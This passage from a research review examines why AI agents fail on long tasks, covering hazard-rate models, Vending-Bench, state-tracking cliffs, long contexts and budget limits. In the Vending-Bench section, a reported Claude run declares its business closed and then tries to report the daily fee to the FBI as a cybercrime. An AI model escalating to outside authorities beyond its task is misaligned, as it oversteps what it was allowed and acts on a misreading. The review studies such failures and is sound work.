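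The researchers lengthened the operating-system and database tasks by inserting steps that the agent could not skip, such as checks of file permissions. They lengthened the web and robot tasks by joining separate tasks. In every setting, success held up or fell slowly at first and then dropped sharply, though the drop came at very different points. Web agents failed after only a few extensions, while agents working with operating systems and databases lasted longer. The robot's success fell steeply almost at once. In one example, an agent could move a coloured cube reliably but failed completely when the task needed three moves in a row.

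These drops are hard to compare with the geometric baseline because the plots count subtasks, and one subtask may take several actions. Joining tasks also lowers the success rate even when there is no cliff. An agent that completes 60% of single web tasks would complete 22% of sets of three, if the tasks are equally hard and it has to complete all of them.

Another language model then classified the failed runs into seven types, such as bad plans, false assumptions and forgotten instructions. Planning errors and memory failures became more prominent as tasks got longer. In one example, an agent filters a shop's results to new items, browses for a long time and then puts a refurbished one in the basket, although the instruction to buy a new one is still in its context. These labels are less certain than the success rates. On 40 failed runs, two experts reached an agreement score of 0.61, where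 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The model reached 0.84 with one expert, which shows that it could imitate that person's judgments, but those judgments may not have been right.

### Running a vending machine

Some work has no single point of success or failure. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine with $500 in starting money and a $2 daily fee. The agent had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and collect the money. Each step was easy, but a run could last 2,000 messages. The agent saw only the most recent 30,000 tokens and could store notes elsewhere.

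Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final worth of $2,218 over five runs. A person who tried the task once, for five hours, finished with $844. But Claude's worst run ended with $476 and no sales. Every model had runs that went badly wrong, usually after the same small misunderstanding. The agent would try to stock the machine on the morning of the supplier's stated delivery date, before the goods had arrived. It then treated the error message as a crisis instead of waiting a few hours.

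In Claude's shortest run, the agent declared the business closed, then tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. OpenAI's o3-mini began describing its tool calls in prose instead of making them, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the simulation ended. Agents rarely recovered, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did after giving up early. Hundreds of messages later, it used the date on an old email to work out that its goods had arrived, and started selling again.

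Running out of memory doesn't seem to be the main reason sales stop. Claude's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its context filled up, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's stopped 24 days before. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the context filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. When Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini a longer memory, it did worse.

*Vending-Bench 2* is the newer version from Andon Labs, the company Backlund and Petersson founded. Each run simulates a full year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may cheat, deliver late or go out of business, but agents have better tools for notes and reminders. The best models use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of getting worse.

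GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515, plus or minus $1,074, over five runs. If one run had ended near zero, the spread would be several times larger, so none can have collapsed as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, while the older Grok 4.3 had averaged $35.

An agent can now score poorly because of bad business decisions rather than the kind of breakdown that ended the earlier runs. Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in November, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model recognised the simulation and remembered details of the original paper. It suspected that a supplier's closure was a trap, placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices, and bargained weakly.

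### Fine or badly derailed

In their survey, Chen and colleagues conclude that independent errors are a useful starting assumption but not an established law. They say that over long tasks, an agent either does fine or goes catastrophically off course, and that nobody can yet reliably predict what triggers the catastrophic failures.

Their main evidence for two-sided outcomes is the original Vending-Bench, so the description fits the models of early 2025 better than the current leaders. Even in that benchmark, the trigger was often identifiable afterwards, since many of the failures began with a misread delivery date. The pattern also resembles the two-state process Miranda proposed, on track and off track, except that a run that goes off track has almost no chance of recovering.

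The geometric baseline is compatible with runs that end either well or very badly. Suppose each delivery carries a 3% risk of a derailment from which the agent never recovers. The agent would get through 20 deliveries 54% of the time and 40 deliveries 30% of the time, and its success curve would have a 90-to-10 ratio of 22, the same as the baseline's.

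## Does the risk of failure rise or fall as a task goes on?

In that example, the fortieth delivery is as risky as the first. A real agent's risk could rise because old work and mistakes fill its context, or fall because it gets past the confusing part and then knows what to do. When a task repeats a simple operation, experimenters can score every step and see which happens. The dispute about longer work has relied mostly on METR's software tasks, where the data for each run record only how long the task takes a human and whether the agent passed. They don't show when an agent went wrong, so claims about how its risk changes come from comparing short tasks with long ones.

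### One half-life per model

In his 2025 half-life essay, Ord drew exponential curves over METR's published success rates for six models. The exponential curves fitted about as well overall as METR's logistic curves, better for some models and worse for others. Ord preferred the exponential because it has one parameter instead of two. If the exponential is right, a model's half-life, which is the same as METR's 50% horizon, determines its success rate at every task length.

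Success rates already appeared to fall more slowly than a constant hazard rate predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, where a constant hazard rate predicts 0.32. Ord considered this within the margin of error. The people METR timed were further from the prediction. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard rate predicts about 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but their success rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, or that the graph combines results from people of different ability.

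The essay proposed a constant hazard rate as the default assumption until someone made a formal comparison with the alternatives.

### Adding a shape parameter

Gus Hamilton made such a comparison in January 2026, using the Weibull curve, a standard tool of survival analysis:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

The scale λ stretches or shrinks the whole curve. The shape k determines how the hazard rate changes, because each doubling of t multiplies it by 2ᵏ⁻¹. If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant, as in the half-life model. If k is above 1, risk rises with time, as with a tyre that wears out. If k is below 1, risk falls, as with a batch of appliances in which the faulty ones break early.

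Ord (2026), in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, reports that Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. The table shows how much success rates vary with k when the 50% horizon stays the same.

| Task length | k = 1 | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Half the 50% horizon | 71% | 63% | 58% |
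| Twice the 50% horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

A Weibull curve always fits at least as well as an exponential, since the exponential is a special case of it. Ord was persuaded because the shape parameter k was significantly below 1 for every model. Ord now writes that AI agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that their risk declines as the task goes on.

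Newer models had a better λ but much the same k. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a k closer to that of humans, because its 50% horizon was excellent and its 80% horizon only average. But its estimated k was ordinary, which Ord found puzzling and tentatively attributed to noise.

A low k can also have more mundane causes. METR refitted its logistic curve for Claude Opus 4.6 after changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. The 80% horizon went from roughly a tenth of the 50% horizon to more than a fifth, closer to the third that a constant hazard rate predicts. A good part of the apparent fall in this model's risk therefore depends on a few failures at tasks that should have been easy.

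Errors in the human times have a similar effect, because random errors flatten a success curve and a flatter curve has a lower k. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of 4.

The Weibull curve isn't clearly the right one either. METR's logistic formula fitted slightly better in Hamilton's comparison, and when METR used several formulas to predict results on families of tasks left out of the fit, the Weibull and logistic formulas did about equally well. The two differ greatly at very high reliability, which a later section discusses.

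### Many tasks, one curve

Even without these measurement problems, a slowly declining curve would not show that agents become less likely to fail as they work. An agent could produce such a curve with a constant risk of failure within every task, for example if half of all tasks had a half-life of 1 hour and the other half had a half-life of 100 hours.

| Human time | Success on the harder half | Success on the easier half | Average |
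|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 99% | 75% |
| 10 hours | 0.1% | 93% | 47% |
| 100 hours | Almost 0% | 50% | 25% |

Extrapolating from the average success rate of 75% at one hour with a constant hazard rate gives a prediction of 5% at ten hours, but the true figure is 47%. The hazard rate calculated from the average drops from 0.35 per hour at the start to less than 0.01 per hour at ten hours, even though no individual task's hazard rate changes. It drops because the agent fails nearly all of the harder tasks by ten hours, so almost all the remaining successes are on easier ones. The 90-to-10 ratio is about 730 for the average, but 22 for each half on its own.

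Ord warns of this problem in a footnote to the 2025 essay. Averaging tasks with different hazard rates would make the overall rate appear to decline, even if it is constant within every task. The 2026 post doesn't return to the point.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, turns the footnote into a proof. The simplest case is the curve from the section on software work, with a 50% horizon of two hours and odds of success that halve with each doubling of length. Give every task a constant failure rate r, and let r vary from task to task following an exponential distribution with mean 1/h. The average success rate at length t is then

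S(t) = ∫₀^∞ e⁻ʳᵗ · h e⁻ʰʳ dr = h / (h + t)

With h equal to two hours, this gives success rates of 67% at one hour, 50% at two hours and 33% at four hours, the same as on the logistic curve. Zhao shows that some such mixture exists whenever doubling the task length cuts the odds of success by no more than half, which is equivalent to the 80% horizon being at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Zhao estimates that nine of the ten strongest models in METR's newer data release meet this condition.

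The same curve can also come from kinds of task that each fail abruptly. Suppose the agent always succeeds at each kind of task up to some breaking length and always fails beyond it. If 20% of the kinds break within 30 minutes, another 13% between 30 minutes and one hour, 17% between one and two hours, and 17% between two and four hours, the average success rate is again 67% at one hour, 50% at two and 33% at four.

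Zhao's general result covers tasks that share one Weibull shape k but differ in difficulty. If a Weibull curve with shape 0.6 describes the average over such tasks, the shape within each task could be 0.6 or anything higher, so the risk within a task could be falling, constant or rising. Hamilton's estimates are therefore lower limits on k within a task, as is the human figure of 0.37, which also pools different people.

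### Running the same task twice

Running each task more than once gives information that the average success rate doesn't. An agent that averages 50% will pass both of two attempts on about a quarter of tasks if every attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, but on half of them if it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest.

Zhao found that the gap between the one-run curve and the two-run curve (pass^2, in the terms of the first section) depends on k. Write the chance of completing a task of length t as

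p = exp(−Z(t/s)ᵏ)

where s is a scale and Z is the task's hidden difficulty, which survival analysts call frailty. If the attempts are independent, the chance that two both succeed is

p² = exp(−2Z(t/s)ᵏ) = exp(−Z(2¹ᐟᵏ t/s)ᵏ)

So requiring two successes lowers the success rate exactly as much as making the task 2¹ᐟᵏ times longer. This holds for every value of Z, so it also holds for the average over tasks, however much Z varies among them. The factor 2¹ᐟᵏ, which we call the stretch factor, is 2 when risk is constant during a task, below 2 when risk rises, and above 2 when risk falls.

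For the curve with a two-hour horizon, the chance of passing both attempts would be as follows. In the rising case, k = 2, so the hazard rate grows in proportion to time.

| Human time | One attempt | Both, constant risk | Both, rising risk | Both, abrupt failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% | 67% | 74% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% | 50% | 59% | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 33% | 41% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% | 20% | 26% | 33% |

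When a model's attempts at the same task agree more often, the two-run curve lies closer to the one-run curve, and the calculation more strongly suggests rising risk. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were unanimous, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

That comparison doesn't by itself rule out constant risk, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would also produce more agreement between attempts than a single success rate would. On the curve above, with constant risk in each task, the success rates of two-hour tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so an agent would pass all six attempts on 14% of them and fail all six on another 14%. But GPT-5 passed every attempt on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon and failed every attempt on another third.

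### What METR's repeated runs show

Zhao estimated 1/k for each model from METR's two public data releases, which contain 170 and 228 tasks and have 155 tasks in common. The older release includes five of the strongest models, defined as those with horizons of at least 100 minutes, and the newer one includes ten. The main analysis used every pair of runs of the same task. A stricter one used only pairs from different batches, with start times at least an hour apart, in case a shared cause, such as a server problem, had made runs in the same batch agree.

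The table converts the stricter analysis's estimates of 1/k to stretch factors, with 95% intervals. An interval entirely below 2 points to rising risk.

| Model | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.30 (1.15–1.70) | – |
| o3 | 1.31 (1.13–1.70) | 1.38 (1.16–1.84) |
| GPT-5 | 1.23 (1.09–1.45) | 1.36 (1.17–1.76) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.35 (1.12–1.73) | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 1.18 (1.02–1.52) | – |
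| Claude Opus 4 | – | 1.59 (1.29–2.28) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | – | 1.43 (1.21–1.95) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 1.48 (1.21–2.07) |

The results for all five models in the older release suggest rising risk. In the newer release, only five of the ten models had enough runs in separate batches, and the results for three of those five also suggest rising risk. An interval entirely above 2 would have indicated falling risk, but no model in either release had one in any of the formal analyses. Zhao describes this as a failure to detect falling risk, not as evidence against it.

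The result is much weaker when the analysis uses only tasks that METR timed with real people. With all pairs of runs, the results for nine of the ten models in the newer release suggest rising risk. With the timed tasks alone, none do, although three of five in the older release still do. Zhao could test six models using only tasks with estimated times, and none of those results suggest rising risk either. Smaller samples give wider intervals, but the estimates also changed. Across all the models in the newer release that Zhao could test, the median stretch factor was about 1.6 for all tasks, 1.7 for timed ones and 2.0 for estimated ones. The combined figure is lower than the figure for either group alone, so some of the apparent rise may come from mixing the two. Zhao considers this and errors in the human times as possible explanations but doesn't settle on either.

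The calculation also rests on several assumptions that METR's data cannot confirm:

- **Independent attempts.** Once we know the task, one attempt's result must carry no information about another's. Using separate batches helps, but some causes of agreement could last for days. Zhao's own check for extra agreement within batches would usually miss a modest correlation of 0.1.
- **The same spread of difficulty at every length.** Long tasks must not be more varied, or harder for their length, than short ones.
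- **No selection in the reruns.** If METR reran certain hard, long tasks more often, the estimate could shift.
- **A logistic success curve.** The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes found by Nguyen and Fithian is a departure from this, though it matters less for the strongest models.
- **Long tasks that begin like short ones.** A task that takes a person an hour must behave like the first hour of a longer task.

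Some of these worries have partial answers. METR's short and long tasks come largely from different sources. But when Zhao kept only tasks from HCAST, the largest source, risk still appeared to rise for five of five and nine of ten models. Leaving out tasks shorter than 8 minutes gave four of five and nine of ten. Random errors in the recorded human times would raise the stretch factor, so correcting for them would strengthen the case for rising risk.

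The last assumption is different, because METR never observes the same task at two lengths. Without that assumption, we can't infer from a high k what happens during a run. A high k then means only that a task's chance of failure grows more than proportionally with the time a person needs for it, which could happen if longer tasks contain disproportionately hard problems.

### Human time as a difficulty rating

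Jacob Hilton had already proposed a similar account of METR's curve in reply to Ord's original essay. His *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length like a chess player's rating. With Bradley–Terry scores, a player's odds of winning equal the ratio of that player's score to the opponent's. In Hilton's account, the hardest part of a task alone decides whether the model succeeds, and a longer task is more likely to contain a very hard part because it has more parts.

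To put this in numbers, draw n random numbers for the task and m for the model, all from the same distribution. The model succeeds if its highest number beats the task's highest. Each of the n + m numbers is equally likely to be the highest overall, so the chance of success is

m / (m + n)

If n is proportional to human time, this is the same logistic curve, with the odds of success halving each time human time doubles. A constant hazard rate produces only a similar curve. Hilton also predicts the slope, which METR estimates from the data. For the 14 AI models in METR's data at the time, the odds fell by a factor of between 1.6 and 2.2 with each doubling, reasonably close to the predicted 2. Most of the factors were slightly below 2, as expected if human time is a noisy measure of n. Newer models fit the prediction less well, with Zhao's estimates implying a factor of about 1.5 for Claude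 Opus 4.6.

In this account, it makes no sense to ask whether risk rises or falls as the task goes on, because the hard part could come in the first minute or the last. As Hilton says, this account is weak because models also fail at parts easier than the hardest one, and the half-life account is weak because models can recover from small errors.

In a reply to the post, Ord liked Hilton's idea but found it odd to compare only the highest numbers. Ord suggested a gauntlet instead, in which the agent must pass every part and each part has its own random chance of success. If all the chances are equal, the gauntlet reduces to the half-life model, and if one part is far harder than the others, it approaches Hilton's account. Ord also described the constant hazard rate as a first approximation that something better would eventually replace.

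METR's tasks do vary in the way Hilton's account requires. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, gave each task its own difficulty and found that a sizable share were as hard for AI models as typical tasks 22 times as long. Some of that spread comes from measurement error. In the discussion under the post, a statistician who works with METR pointed out that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had human times from real attempts, and that Moss's figure for the spread includes errors in the times for the rest.

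It is hard to tell Hilton's account from a chain of steps by repeating runs. Suppose the task's numbers stay fixed from one attempt to the next, but the model's are redrawn each time. At the 50% horizon, two attempts would both succeed a third of the time, exactly as in a mixture of tasks with constant risk. If the model's numbers also stay fixed, the attempts at a task either all succeed or all fail. METR's data lie between these two cases, so an account without a hazard rate can produce the same kind of agreement between attempts that would indicate rising risk under Zhao's calculation.

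### Cutting one task at several lengths

Zhao proposes observing the same task at several lengths and running each version many times. For example, an experimenter could take an eight-hour project and write tests for the state it should be in after one, two and four hours of human work. Some agents would get the whole project and others only the first part. Each curve would then come from a single task, so differences between easy and hard tasks would no longer affect it.

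The predictions are far enough apart to test. If an agent completes the first hour's work 80% of the time, its success on longer versions of that task would be:

| Task cut at | Falling risk (k = 0.6) | Constant risk | Rising risk (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 71% | 64% | 41% |
| 4 hours | 60% | 41% | 3% |
| 8 hours | 46% | 17% | Almost 0% |

Six runs per version would be too few, since a measured rate of 64% would have a standard error of about 20 percentage points. A hundred runs would reduce that to about 5. The experiment would also need many different projects, because any single project could easily have an unusually hard third hour. If Hilton is right, there should be sudden drops at the hardest parts of each project, which come at different points in different projects, and little further decline between those drops.

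Parts of this experiment have been done on simpler tasks. Raju and Netrapalli cut one task at several lengths by asking for only the first c moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, and the models still collapsed as c grew. Mittal gave agents identical task instances in three formats, so a difference between formats couldn't come from one set of tasks being harder. Neither study used the open-ended software work that the dispute is about.

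It would also help to give some agents only the first hour's work and others the whole project, then compare how the two groups do in that hour. If the agents with the whole project already do worse, a longer assignment makes every step riskier from the start, which is the possibility that Hou and colleagues' experiments left open. If the groups do equally well at first and the hazard rate rises later for agents with the whole project, the cause is something that built up during the run. Zhao suggests also planting errors partway through, which would show how much of that rise comes from the agent's own mistakes and how often it recovers from them.

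## What makes a drop abrupt rather than gradual?

Success may fall because a model loses track of the situation, struggles with a long context, reaches a limit that someone set, or meets a subtask it can't do. Self-conditioning can make any of these problems worse after a first error. These causes should produce different curves, but even a perfectly measured curve doesn't show which one is responsible. An experimenter can test each cause by changing something related to it and checking whether the drop moves.

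| Cause | Predicted curve | Change that should move the drop |
|---|---|---|
| Losing track of state | Flat up to some number of facts, then steep | Fewer facts to track in a task with as many steps |
| Long context | Gradual decline, with a step where the text no longer fits | Less irrelevant text |
| Budget limit | A step | A higher limit |
| Harder subtasks | Depends on where the hard parts fall | A longer task with equally hard parts |

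### Losing track of the world

An agent that moves objects between rooms has to keep track of where each one is. If it can track only about a dozen facts, it should do well up to that number and badly beyond it. Utsho and colleagues suggest that this kind of limit could explain their puzzle results, since models often stated the rules correctly and then broke them.

Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, tested the idea in three simulated environments, where a program knows the true state of the world after every step:

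- In StatefulPuzzle, the agent moves objects between rooms and containers in a required order.
- In GraphNav, it finds its way to a room through doors that depend on keys and switches.
- In ToolDAG, it calls a series of tools, some of which need the results of earlier calls.

The study varied the state size, which is how many things the agent must track (5, 10, 20 or 40), and the state dependency, which is how many conditions its actions depend on (1, 2, 4 or 6). Each of the 16 combinations had 100 runs of at most 40 steps each. At every step, the model chose an action based on a written record of the world, and a second call to the model updated the record. A third call checked the action but could not change it.

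In StatefulPuzzle, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded every time at size 5 and never at size 20 or 40. At size 10, its success depended on the state dependency. GPT-4o mini's main drop came later, near size 20. In GraphNav, success fell as either size or state dependency rose, and in ToolDAG, higher dependency lowered success even at size 5.

Song and Cai counted a drop as a cliff only if they had strong statistical evidence that success fell by more than 30 percentage points between neighbouring sizes. This threshold is sensible because each size is double the last. If every extra fact added the same risk, doubling the number of facts would square the success rate, which would lower it by at most 25 points (from 50% to 25%).

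Claude's drop was much steeper than that. If the 100 runs were independent, a perfect score means the true success rate was probably at least 97%, and a score of zero means it was probably at most 3%. Going from 97% to 3% requires the accumulated risk, −ln(S), to grow about 115-fold while the state size grows fourfold. Even risk that grew with the cube of the state size would increase only 64-fold. This is a real cliff, but in state size rather than task length.

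Some of the sharpness may come from the experiment's design. Song and Cai chose StatefulPuzzle for their main tests because it was the only environment to pass a pilot test, which required a drop of at least 20 points in both models. The 40-step limit could also create a cliff if larger worlds take more actions to solve, but Song and Cai don't report how many runs reached the limit. A long context is a less likely cause, since the model worked from a compact record of a few dozen facts.

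They also compared the record with the true state to see whether the record or the actions failed first. In 71–78% of failed runs near the cliff, the record had become mostly wrong before the first invalid action, typically two steps earlier. The invalid action came first in at most 3%. For Claude in StatefulPuzzle, the record's average accuracy fell from 84% three steps before the first invalid action to 39% at that action.

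This is good evidence that losing track of the world causes the failures, but it doesn't explain why they become common so suddenly as the world grows. If the record had the same small chance of going wrong at every step, it would still go wrong before the actions did, but the success rate would follow the geometric baseline.

In a finer scan of StatefulPuzzle at the lowest dependency, the critical state size was 9.8 for Llama 3 70B, 14.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-4o and 18.9 for GPT-4o mini. Song and Cai conclude that stronger models reach the boundary later, but GPT-4o mini reached it later than GPT-4o, the larger and stronger model. The critical size may depend as much on how well a model works with this scaffold as on its general ability.

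Song and Cai tested task length separately. They report a statistically significant effect but give no success rates, so we can't tell whether success falls gradually or abruptly as tasks get longer at a fixed state size.

Song and Cai use "phase transition" only as a description, in what they call an "operational finite-grid sense". Their definition requires only a large enough drop between two neighbouring tested values, and many smooth curves would meet it if the values were far enough apart. In physics, the transition in a small sample is slightly blurred, and the blur shrinks predictably as the sample grows. An equivalent finding for agents would need a second quantity, perhaps the number of steps, that narrows the drop according to some law as it increases, and Song and Cai don't look for one.

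Losing track of state doesn't always produce a cliff. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), the model Qwen3-235B worked on tasks of 5 to 18 steps, some of which had to come before others. When it relied on the transcript of its earlier work, without extended reasoning, it succeeded 34–50% of the time across that range. When outside software tracked which steps were allowed and enforced the rules, it succeeded 91–98% of the time. Poor tracking seems to have caused most of the failures, but success was already low on the smallest tasks and did not collapse on the larger ones.

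### Longer contexts

A model's context window is the largest amount of text it can take in at once. Success should decline gradually if the model uses its context a little less accurately with every added page, but it should drop at the point where the text outgrows the window.

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models at eight lengths, doubling from 8,000 to about 1 million tokens. The tasks included finding facts, tracing links in a graph, answering questions about documents and understanding code. Up to 128,000 tokens, most models' combined scores (on a scale of 0 to 100) fell by a roughly constant number of points with each doubling.

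Beyond 128,000 tokens, the models' scores diverged. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash lost only 5 to 15 points by 1 million tokens. When the length doubled to 256,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.5 dropped from 66.4 to 54.4 and GLM-4.7 from 30.1 to 7.0.

When a text was longer than a model's advertised window, the testing software cut out the middle of the text. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the abrupt drops therefore reflect both real weakness at long lengths and the missing text. If a window holds 200,000 tokens and the text has 256,000, the model sees 78% of the text. Even a model that reads perfectly would then drop to 78% on questions that need one randomly placed fact, and to about 14% (0.78⁸) on questions that need eight scattered facts.

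The scoring may also make the drop sharper. The combined score is the harmonic mean of three category scores, which is pulled toward the lowest. Scores of 90, 90 and 30 have an ordinary average of 70 but a harmonic mean of 54, so a collapse in one category can look like a collapse in general ability.

The decline also varied greatly by skill. GPT-5.2 averaged 88 at finding facts over lengths up to 128,000 tokens, but 47 over the whole range. It still averaged 98 at learning to label items from examples over the whole range.

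Some of the ATLAS tasks also get harder as they get longer. In GraphWalks, for example, the text describes a graph, so a longer text means a larger graph to search. Hong, Troynikov and Huber, in *Context Rot* (2025), cite the same task as an example of benchmarks confusing length with difficulty. They kept the difficulty constant by giving 18 models the same question and the same sentence containing the answer, and varying only the amount of irrelevant text around it.

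The models still did worse as the text grew. They declined faster when the answer was less similar in meaning to the question, and misleading sentences did more harm in longer texts. Surprisingly, the models found the hidden sentence more easily when the sentences around it were in random order. In another test, they answered questions about past conversations much better when given about 300 relevant tokens than when given the full history of about 113,000.

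Chroma, which published the study, sells a database for retrieving relevant text, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long contexts cause problems. But it released its code, and the study's design rules out harder questions as the explanation for the decline. Hong and colleagues describe an uneven decline rather than a common threshold, and say they can't explain the mechanism. Their experiments show that length alone can lower performance, but not that it causes cliffs.

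### One message or several

A long conversation can be hard even when it contains little text. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 instructions for tasks such as programming, arithmetic and summarising into small pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. The 15 models tested scored on average 39% lower than when they received the whole instruction at once. When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, scores were about 95% of those with the original instructions, so rewording explains little of the loss.

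Most of the loss was in reliability. For each instruction, Laban and colleagues compared a model's better attempts (the 90th percentile of its scores) with its worse ones (the 10th percentile). In conversation, the better attempts scored only 16% lower, but the gap between better and worse more than doubled.

They then split 31 instructions into one to eight pieces, given one per turn, and tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Both became unreliable as soon as there were two pieces, and further splitting made little difference. Compounding errors would not produce this step and plateau. If a second turn cut success from 90% to 65%, and every later turn cut it by the same proportion, success would fall to 9% by the eighth turn.

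The drop probably happens because models answer too early. They guess at missing details, propose a full solution, and then keep it when the real details arrive. Repeating the whole instruction at the end of the conversation raised GPT-4o's score from 59% to 77%, but it scored 93% when it got the whole instruction once, at the start. The earlier conversation was still hurting performance, since the final turn contained all the information and missing details can't explain the remaining gap.

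### Limits on tokens, time and turns

A limit on tokens, time or turns can produce an almost vertical drop. Suppose an agent never makes a mistake, uses an average of 1,000 tokens per step, and has a budget of 100,000 tokens. If every step used exactly 1,000 tokens, the agent would finish every task of up to 100 steps and none longer than that, so its 90-to-10 ratio would be 1.

Real token usage varies from step to step, which makes the drop slightly less abrupt. If the standard deviation for one step is also 1,000 tokens, and steps vary independently, the agent would finish within budget about 90% of the time at 88 steps and 10% of the time at 114. That drop still takes only a 1.3-fold increase in task length, even though the agent is just as capable at step 114 as at step 1.

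Limits like these are common in agent tests. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied Terminal-Bench, in which agents carry out tasks by typing commands. More than half of the failed attempts had run out of time, though the share ranged from 18% to 68% depending on the scaffold.

They then allowed some of the agents up to 32 times as long. Few runs then timed out, except those with small models. GPT-5.4 had scored about 20 points higher in one scaffold than in another, and most of that gap disappeared with the extra time, so the lower-scoring scaffold had mainly been slower. But every model they tested this way still failed some tasks, and for most models the time limit was no longer the reason.

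Agents can also manage a budget badly. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave agents millions of items to label and far too few tokens to read them one by one, so the agents had to build a method that used fewer tokens, such as a small program. Of 60 runs, 21 hit the limit of 5 million tokens, and eight of those had delivered no output, even though the agents could check their remaining budget at any time.

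Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the 21 runs without enforcing the budget. Claude Opus 5's average score at detecting AI-written text rose from 0.71 to 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the budget did not explain most of the poor results. Across all 60 runs, the number that fell clearly short of the model's own accuracy on single items went from 48 to 47.

One agent stopped early because it misjudged the length of the task. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened a file of more than two million items with a tool that showed only the first 50 kilobytes, which held 49 lines. It ignored the tool's notice that the file continued, submitted 49 answers, and finished with about 4.95 million tokens unused. An agent that always did this would handle small files completely but fail on any file longer than the tool's first page. Its success rate would drop abruptly at that length, even though it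 never came close to its token limit.

Several limits may apply at once, and a run can end because of a limit other than the advertised one. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), where AI agents build scaffolds for other agents, one scaffold's 800-turn cap ended four runs after one to two hours, although the test allowed four hours.

To rule out such limits, an experimenter must first record why each run ended. *Async-RBench* (2026) keeps that reason separate from the score, and *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) sorts unsolved coding tasks by whether the agent ran out of time, ran out of steps or submitted a wrong answer. Leaving out the runs that hit a limit would make the agent look too reliable on long tasks, because these are often the runs that were going badly.

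The next step is to raise the limit. If a token budget causes the drop, doubling the budget should move the drop to about twice the task length. If the drop stays where it was, something else is causing it. It also helps to run a known correct solution under the same limits. Buchanan and colleagues found Terminal-Bench tasks whose memory or disk limits were too tight even for the reference solution or the grading program.

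### Longer tasks that are also harder

In most benchmarks, the long tasks are different tasks from the short ones, not extended versions of them, and are often harder. *CirrusBench* (2026), which tests agents on customer-service cases from cloud computing, reports lower success on cases that need more checkpoints to resolve, and attributes this partly to small early errors that compound. But those cases are probably also more difficult, so the comparison can't show whether length or difficulty made the agents fail.

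A single difficult subtask can cause an abrupt drop if it appears only in tasks above a certain length. Suppose an agent gets 99% of ordinary steps right but succeeds at moving a live database only 10% of the time. If every task of 20 steps or more includes such a move and no shorter task does, success falls from 83% at 19 steps to 8% at 20, even though the agent is no worse at ordinary steps in the longer task. This could easily happen by accident in a benchmark that takes its short tasks from one source and its long ones from another.

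If the hard subtasks are scattered at random, the curve instead matches the geometric baseline. Suppose 2% of all steps are impossible for the agent and the rest are trivial. The share of n-step tasks without an impossible step is 0.98ⁿ, so the agent can solve 36% of 50-step tasks. An agent that slipped at random on 2% of steps would have the same success rate, and only repeated attempts at the same tasks would distinguish the two.

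A cliff can also appear without any single hard subtask, if every step gets harder as the task grows, as checking for duplicates did in Serval's ledgers. Compare a constant error rate of 0.1% per step with one that starts at 0.1% for a 10-step task and grows in proportion to the task's length:

| Steps in the task | Constant error rate | Error rate grows with length |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 99% |
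| 50 | 95% | 78% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% |
| 200 | 82% | 2% |

The growing error rate gives the same curve as a hazard rate that rises in proportion to the steps taken, with a 90-to-10 ratio of about 4.7. Song and Cai expect accumulating errors to cause a gradual decline and limited capacity to cause a sudden one, but accumulating errors can also cause a sudden decline if longer tasks have harder steps. A steep curve alone therefore doesn't show that a model has reached a fixed capacity.

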